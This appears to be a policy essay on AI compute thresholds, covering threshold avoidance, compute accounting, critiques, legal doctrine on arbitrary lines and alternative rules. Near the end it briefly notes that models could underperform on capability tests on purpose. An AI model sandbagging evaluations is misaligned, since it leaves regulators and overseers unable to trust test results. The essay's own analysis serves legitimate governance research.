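Tax economists use the term "bunching" for a cluster of people just short of a threshold, and they look for it where slightly more income would mean a sudden jump in tax. A cluster on the side where the rule doesn't apply is better evidence of avoidance than a cluster near a round number, which isn't enough on its own. House prices also cluster near round numbers, even though there is no rule to avoid.

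Nuclear tests show this pattern. Sykes found that Soviet yields between 1976 and mid-1988 clustered around 40, 88 and 138 kilotons, and thought that the 150-kiloton limit mainly explained the highest cluster. American tests had a similar peak slightly below 150 kilotons, which Kidder, quoted by Sykes, attributed partly to the US testing large weapons at reduced yield. Both countries kept weapons with yields above the test limit. They also used the almost two years between signing the treaty and observing its limit to test bigger designs.

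An AI developer can stay below 10^25 with little sacrifice if its planned model is only slightly above it. Reducing a run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^25 cuts the compute by about 9 per cent. At the usual estimate of threefold yearly efficiency gains, that sets the developer back about one month. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 would have to give up four fifths of its compute, so it would be much less likely to change its plans. Any bunching below the threshold should therefore come mostly from models that would otherwise have been just above it.

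Developers below the threshold have nothing to notify, so a cluster of models there won't appear in the Commission's notifications. The Commission might instead see a gap above the threshold, with surprisingly few models between 1 and 1.5 × 10^25. It could also ask providers for their compute records. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers of general-purpose models must document the computational resources used and hand over the documentation on request. Some open-source models are exempt, so these records would be incomplete.

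Even a clear cluster could have two causes. The superpowers had to make their explosions smaller, because a rival was measuring them. AI developers count their own compute, so they can get below a threshold either by using less compute or by reporting less, for example by choosing a lower estimate or leaving out an activity whose status is unclear.

### Itemised accounts as evidence

A regulator could distinguish these cases more easily if developers itemised their compute. A company notifying the European Commission must give its total to two significant figures and describe how it estimated that total, but the guidelines don't require a separate figure for each activity. The imaginary company from earlier, whose total is 1.08 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules, would fall below the threshold if it left out its private synthetic data, and so wouldn't notify the Commission. An itemised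 record would show the omission to anyone who later asked to see the record.

Itemising can also reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the company knows its 7 × 10^24 operations of pre-training to within 5 per cent, and its 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning and 1.75 × 10^24 of synthetic data to within 20 per cent. The errors are then 0.35, 0.4 and 0.35 × 10^24. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is 0.64 × 10^24, or about 6 per cent of the 1.075 × 10^25 total. This puts the total between 1.01 and 1.14 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. With a 30 per cent margin, the range would have extended below it. If one mistaken assumption affected all three amounts, the errors would add up to 1.1 × 10^24 and the true total could still be below 10^25.

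Using more than one method helps for the same reason. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that two independent seismic methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of 1.6, and that three are accurate to a factor of 1.5. A developer's estimates from chip-hours and from tokens aren't fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. But a regulator with both estimates for all of a developer's models could see whether the developer always relied on the same one, and a developer that switched methods just as a model approached 10^25 would have to explain why.

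## Can any exact figure be defended as more than arbitrary?

The imaginary company with a total of 1.08 × 10^25 under the European Commission's counting rules could agree that its total is correct and still ask why the threshold is 10^25 rather than 1.1 × 10^25. Better records can help determine which side of the threshold a model is on, but they can't justify setting it at 10^25.

Defending an exact figure would require showing that the law needs a threshold, that the threshold should fall within a certain range, and that it should be set at one exact point in that range. Critics who call a threshold arbitrary may doubt any of these claims, and each needs different evidence.

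A legislator can justify having a line by showing that some models deserve scrutiny that would be wasted on others, and that developers need to know in advance which rules apply. Justifying a range takes evidence about the models at either end. In 2023, a legislator who wanted to cover GPT-4 but not PaLM 2 could have put the line anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. To justify an exact figure, the legislator would need evidence that it works better than nearby figures, which is very hard to find. Even when American officials set a chip limit of 4,800 to catch a chip scoring 4,992, a limit of 4,850 would have caught it just as well.

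### The critics and the replies

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker finds "no clear scientific support" for either 10^25 or 10^26. No policy that uses these numbers justifies choosing them over smaller or larger ones. To justify them, drafters would have to predict how risk grows with compute, which Hooker thinks researchers can't yet do. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private details from the training data, also occur far below both thresholds.

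Hooker also points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. The difference in compute is smaller, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the simple formula, Llama took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. It also came out seven months later, when training methods had improved. The example is better evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date than that compute is a poor guide to ability among models of the same age.

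Hooker accepts fixed thresholds for quantities that change little over time, such as speed limits, blood alcohol limits for drivers and the birth weight below which a baby gets extra care. But stability doesn't single out an exact number. Most US states set the drink-driving limit at 0.08 per cent and most European countries set it at 0.05, despite decades of crash data. Stability does keep a reasonable range reasonable over time, an advantage that compute thresholds lack.

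Two lawyers, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, made a similar complaint in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026). They write that the EU and the US adopted different thresholds without explaining either, and that any compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They also worry that developers will avoid the rules by choosing designs that need less compute, or by stopping training at the threshold and releasing a model with more errors and biases. Stopping early should do little damage, because it mainly tempts developers who are close to the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object to compute as the measure, but they accept the need for a line and want clear criteria, because they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty.

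Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. A first filter only has to pick out models worth examining, and the examination can then show which safety measures a model needs. This reply works well for the EU, where the AI Act provides ways to correct misclassifications on both sides of the threshold. It works less well for California's SB 53, which gives officials no power to add smaller models. Legislators only acknowledged in the law that such models may pose catastrophic risks and may then require further legislation.

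Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, concede part of Hooker's point, that regulators should explain how they choose their numbers. They argue that a threshold should cover as many of the most advanced models as the regulator can examine properly. This justifies a range of thresholds, and they don't compare the one they recommend, 10^26, with, say, 8 × 10^25.

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whose firm attacked California's SB 1047, raised a more basic objection on a podcast. According to ABC News, he asked what would happen if 10^26 turned out to be the size of model needed to "cure cancer". He could have asked the same about 10^25 or 10^27, so his objection doesn't concern the exact number. It is stronger against a treaty ban than against SB 1047, which would have let a company train such a model if it took precautions against catastrophic harm. MIRI's team, which proposes a ban,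 accepts that people would lose some useful models.

Anthony Aguirre, who supported the bill, granted that the thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want, but he called it "a poor argument" to conclude that governments should do nothing and hope for the best. That is a good reply to anyone who would scrap a reporting rule because its number is rough, but a weaker defence of his own proposed treaty, because it would ban training above 10^27 and he therefore has to answer Horowitz's question directly.

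### Lines that have to go somewhere

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes defended inexact legal lines in his dissent in *Louisville Gas v. Coleman* (1928), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages that applied only to debts not due within five years. He reasoned that a law that treats night differently from day, or childhood from maturity, has to fix a point in a gradual change. Any such point looks arbitrary on its own, because one slightly to either side would do nearly as well. Since neither logic nor mathematics can fix the point exactly, Holmes thought courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is far from any reasonable one.

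Holmes lost, but the majority objected mainly to taxing loans based on their length, which it considered irrelevant, rather than to the exact cutoff of five years. Hooker's doubts about compute are similar. Holmes's argument can't justify a compute threshold if compute is a poor guide to risk, but if compute is a reasonable guide, his argument is a sufficient reply to a company that would have preferred 1.1 × 10^25.

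The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, makes a related argument about government agencies that must decide without knowing the odds. In one of his examples, the US secretary of the interior had to decide whether to list the flat-tailed horned lizard as a threatened species, but nobody knew how many there were. Scientists had discredited the old way of estimating the population, which was to count droppings, and a newer method hadn't yet produced reliable results. The secretary found that the lizards were surviving across their range, and a court overturned the finding for lack of evidence. Vermeule objects that the opposite finding would have had no better support.

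Vermeule distinguishes first-order reasons, which favour one option over the others, from second-order reasons, which favour choosing some option even if nothing favours any particular one. The secretary had a second-order reason, because the law required a decision, but no first-order reason to decide either way. Vermeule argues that in such cases even tossing a coin can be rational, and that courts ask for the impossible if they keep demanding first-order reasons.

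To recognise these cases, he suggests imagining that the agency had made the opposite choice and checking whether the same objection would apply. It would apply to neighbouring thresholds, since someone who objects to 10^25 because nothing favours it over 1.2 × 10^25 could object to 1.2 × 10^25 for the same reason. But the objections to bans at 10^24 and 10^27 differ. The lower ban would deprive people of more useful models, and the higher one is more likely to permit a catastrophe.

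Even so, Vermeule's argument gives an agency a lot of freedom over the range. He says that when nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes, a rational agency may give the worst case as much or as little weight as it likes compared with the best case, and courts shouldn't insist on pessimism. MIRI's comparison with driving through fog towards a cliff emphasises the worst case, which Vermeule would allow but not require. Two governments with the same evidence could therefore choose 10^24 and 10^27 without either being irrational. Vermeule's theory is about what courts should tolerate, and it doesn't help a government choose between the two.

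### What courts ask of a number

American courts are sometimes less tolerant of arbitrary choices than Vermeule would like. They overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary", "capricious" or an abuse of discretion, and they expect the agency to explain how the facts led to its choice. In *Judulang v. Holder*, the Supreme Court wrote that it would immediately reverse a deportation policy based on a coin toss.

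Courts review numerical limits more leniently. In *WJG Telephone v. FCC* (1982), a federal appeals court held that an agency needn't find the best threshold with precision, as long as it explains how its number relates to the problem. Courts are supposed to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Thin Rationality Review*, which Vermeule co-wrote, argues that agencies often have good reason to make decisions that look arbitrary, and that American courts do review agencies lightly in practice.

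EU judges use a similar standard when they review an EU institution's complex technical judgements. They ask whether the institution made a manifest error, examined the relevant facts carefully and gave adequate reasons. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld limits on a fuel additive of 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. The limits were meant to apply until the Commission developed a way to test the additive's risks. Compute thresholds likewise stand in for tests of dangerous abilities, because regulators don't yet trust those tests.

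Legislators set most of the compute thresholds now in force, and American courts are more reluctant to overturn a statute than an agency's decision. A company would therefore struggle to get SB 53 overturned just by showing that 10^26 is no better than 1.1 × 10^26. The Commission would be more open to legal challenge if it changed the AI Act's threshold itself, because it would have to give reasons for the new figure. It could probably defend the figure by explaining which models the threshold should cover and why it can't examine many more.

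### When the range is wrong

The need to draw a line somewhere explains why a threshold exists, but it doesn't justify choosing a number from a bad range. The threshold could still be ten times too low. Holmes made an exception for lines that are far from any reasonable point. Vermeule wants courts to check that an agency gathered enough information before claiming that no better reason is available.

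The EU's threshold is now open to this objection. In 2024, Heim and Koessler treated models between 10^25 and 10^26 as frontier models, which put the EU's figure at the bottom of that range. Models such as Grok 4 have since been trained with far more compute. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". A company just above 10^25 therefore has more reason to complain that the Commission has not updated the number than that legislators did not choose 1.1 × 10^25 in 2023.

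More research could narrow the range. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators might fund experiments on how quickly training is becoming more efficient. They also suggest raising the threshold if models above it kept showing little risk in evaluations. Such evidence might justify moving a threshold by a factor of three or ten, but it is unlikely ever to justify choosing 10^26 over 1.1 × 10^26.

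### What roundness adds and what it hides

When evidence about risk gives no reason to prefer one number over another, drafters can still choose on convenience. A power of ten is easy to remember and agree on, and using one shows that the drafters know only roughly how large the threshold should be. In Vermeule's terms these are first-order reasons, because they favour 10^25 over 1.2 × 10^25, even though they have nothing to do with danger. They are weak reasons, but they are enough when nothing else distinguishes the options, so drafters can defend an exact power of ten as more than arbitrary in this limited sense.

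The same defence fails when other evidence favours one figure over another. If a regulator knew that a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would cover the models it wanted and 10^25 would cover twice as many, being easier to remember would be a poor reason to choose 10^25.

Readers also can't tell from a round number how much work went into choosing it. The Commission based 10^23 on compute estimates for eight models, while 10^26 first appeared as an example in a research paper. If the Commission had chosen 1.8 × 10^23, the average of its sample, more readers might have asked to see the calculation and noticed how much it depended on the choice of models. Regulators could avoid this problem by publishing the range they considered acceptable alongside the number they chose.

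Using powers of ten also makes revisions too large. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year and note that the largest training runs roughly double between reviews. A regulator tracking the frontier with powers of ten would have to leave the threshold unchanged at two reviews and multiply it by ten at the third. Just before each increase, the rule would cover many models that the regulator no longer wanted to examine, and the increase would then exempt some models that had been covered the day before.

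### Alternatives to a fixed power of ten

Critics and supporters of compute thresholds have proposed several replacements. Most still require someone to choose a number, but some of those numbers are easier to justify.

| Rule | Number someone still has to choose | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-steps, such as 3 × 10^25 | An amount of compute | The same as for a power of ten |
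| A fraction of the largest training run | The fraction | How far behind the frontier new risks appear |
| The 10 to 20 most advanced models | How many models | The regulator's staff and budget |
| Cost or revenue | An amount of money | Which companies can afford to comply |
| Capability tests | A pass mark | Links between the ability and real harm |

Allowing half-steps, such as 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, would be the smallest change. If a regulator may use only powers of ten, the nearest one can be up to 3.2 times too high or too low for the regulator's purpose. Half-steps reduce the largest error to about 1.8 times. California's legislators have already passed a bill that uses one, SB 1047, which set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 in its rule for further training.

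Suppose the Commission could examine 40 models. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 24 above 10^26. If the models between those thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a threshold of about 5 × 10^25 would cover 40. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would cover about 52, which is closer to 40 than the number covered at either power of ten. Choosing 3 rather than 2.8 would still be arbitrary.

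A threshold set relative to the largest training run rises automatically. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator updates it every three months. They forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The total above a fixed threshold of 10^25 would keep growing, with a median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028. With a relative threshold, the regulator doesn't have to choose a new amount of compute every year or two, but it still has to choose the fraction, and a tenth is also a power of ten.

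Relative thresholds have other disadvantages. According to Erben and colleagues, training runs typically take two to six months, so a developer could start a run under one threshold and finish it under another. Leading companies could also shift the threshold by choosing when to disclose their largest runs. And if models become dangerous at some fixed amount of compute, a rising threshold will eventually exempt dangerous models because larger ones exist.

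Other laws use relative limits without much trouble. Hooker's examples include the EU's poverty line, set at 60 per cent of median income, and an American limit on exempt consumer loans that rises with prices. For AI, Hooker would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. This keeps the threshold from going out of date, but someone still has to choose how much weight each part of the index gets and what percentage of models to cover, and 10 per cent covers twice as many as 5.

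If a rule covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a regulator could justify that number from its own budget. If a full examination takes a team three months and the regulator has five teams, it can examine 20 models a year. Erben and colleagues favour covering the top 10 to 20 models, but they list the regulator's actual capacity as an open question. Developers also can't know in advance whether their models will count, because that depends on what competitors train. To make the rule predictable, the regulator has to convert the ranking back into an amount of compute, as Erben and colleagues do when they recommend 10^26.

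When a law combines a compute threshold with a cost limit, its effective threshold can rise as compute gets cheaper. New York's RAISE Act, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, covers models that pass 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, along with models distilled from them. Clark's 2024 estimate for 10^26 operations was $104 million, so the two limits were then almost the same. Erben and colleagues cite research showing that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year. After two years at that rate, 10^26 operations would cost $57 million. A model would then need about 1.75 × 10^26 operations to pass $100 million, so the law's effective threshold for models that aren't distilled would no longer be a power of ten.

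SB 53 also uses revenue, placing additional duties on developers of models above 10^26 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Accountants already measure revenue, so a company can tell whether it is over that limit more easily than it can with compute. But revenue measures the company rather than the model, so a new company with plenty of investment and no sales could train one of the largest models in the world and avoid the additional duties.

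Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but Heim and Koessler point out that a small change in a question's wording can change a model's score, and that failing a test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. Models could also underperform on purpose, or developers could make them do so. A pass mark of 70 per cent on a general test is no easier to defend than 10^25. For some abilities, though, there may be a natural threshold, such as being able to carry out a whole cyberattack without human help.

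If regulators use a compute threshold to select which models get capability tests, as Heim and Koessler propose, the exact figure matters less. But a dangerous model just below the threshold would still go untested unless the regulator had another way to select it.

Legislators can also do without a number. Colorado's 2024 AI law covers systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, however much compute their developers used. This approach suits harms that come from a particular use, but it doesn't identify a general model that could help someone build a weapon. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that, even without a threshold, courts could treat training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen some harm. A judge could then treat models trained with 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP almost alike. But the judge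 would rule only after the harm, and developers would have to guess beforehand how much care the court would expect.
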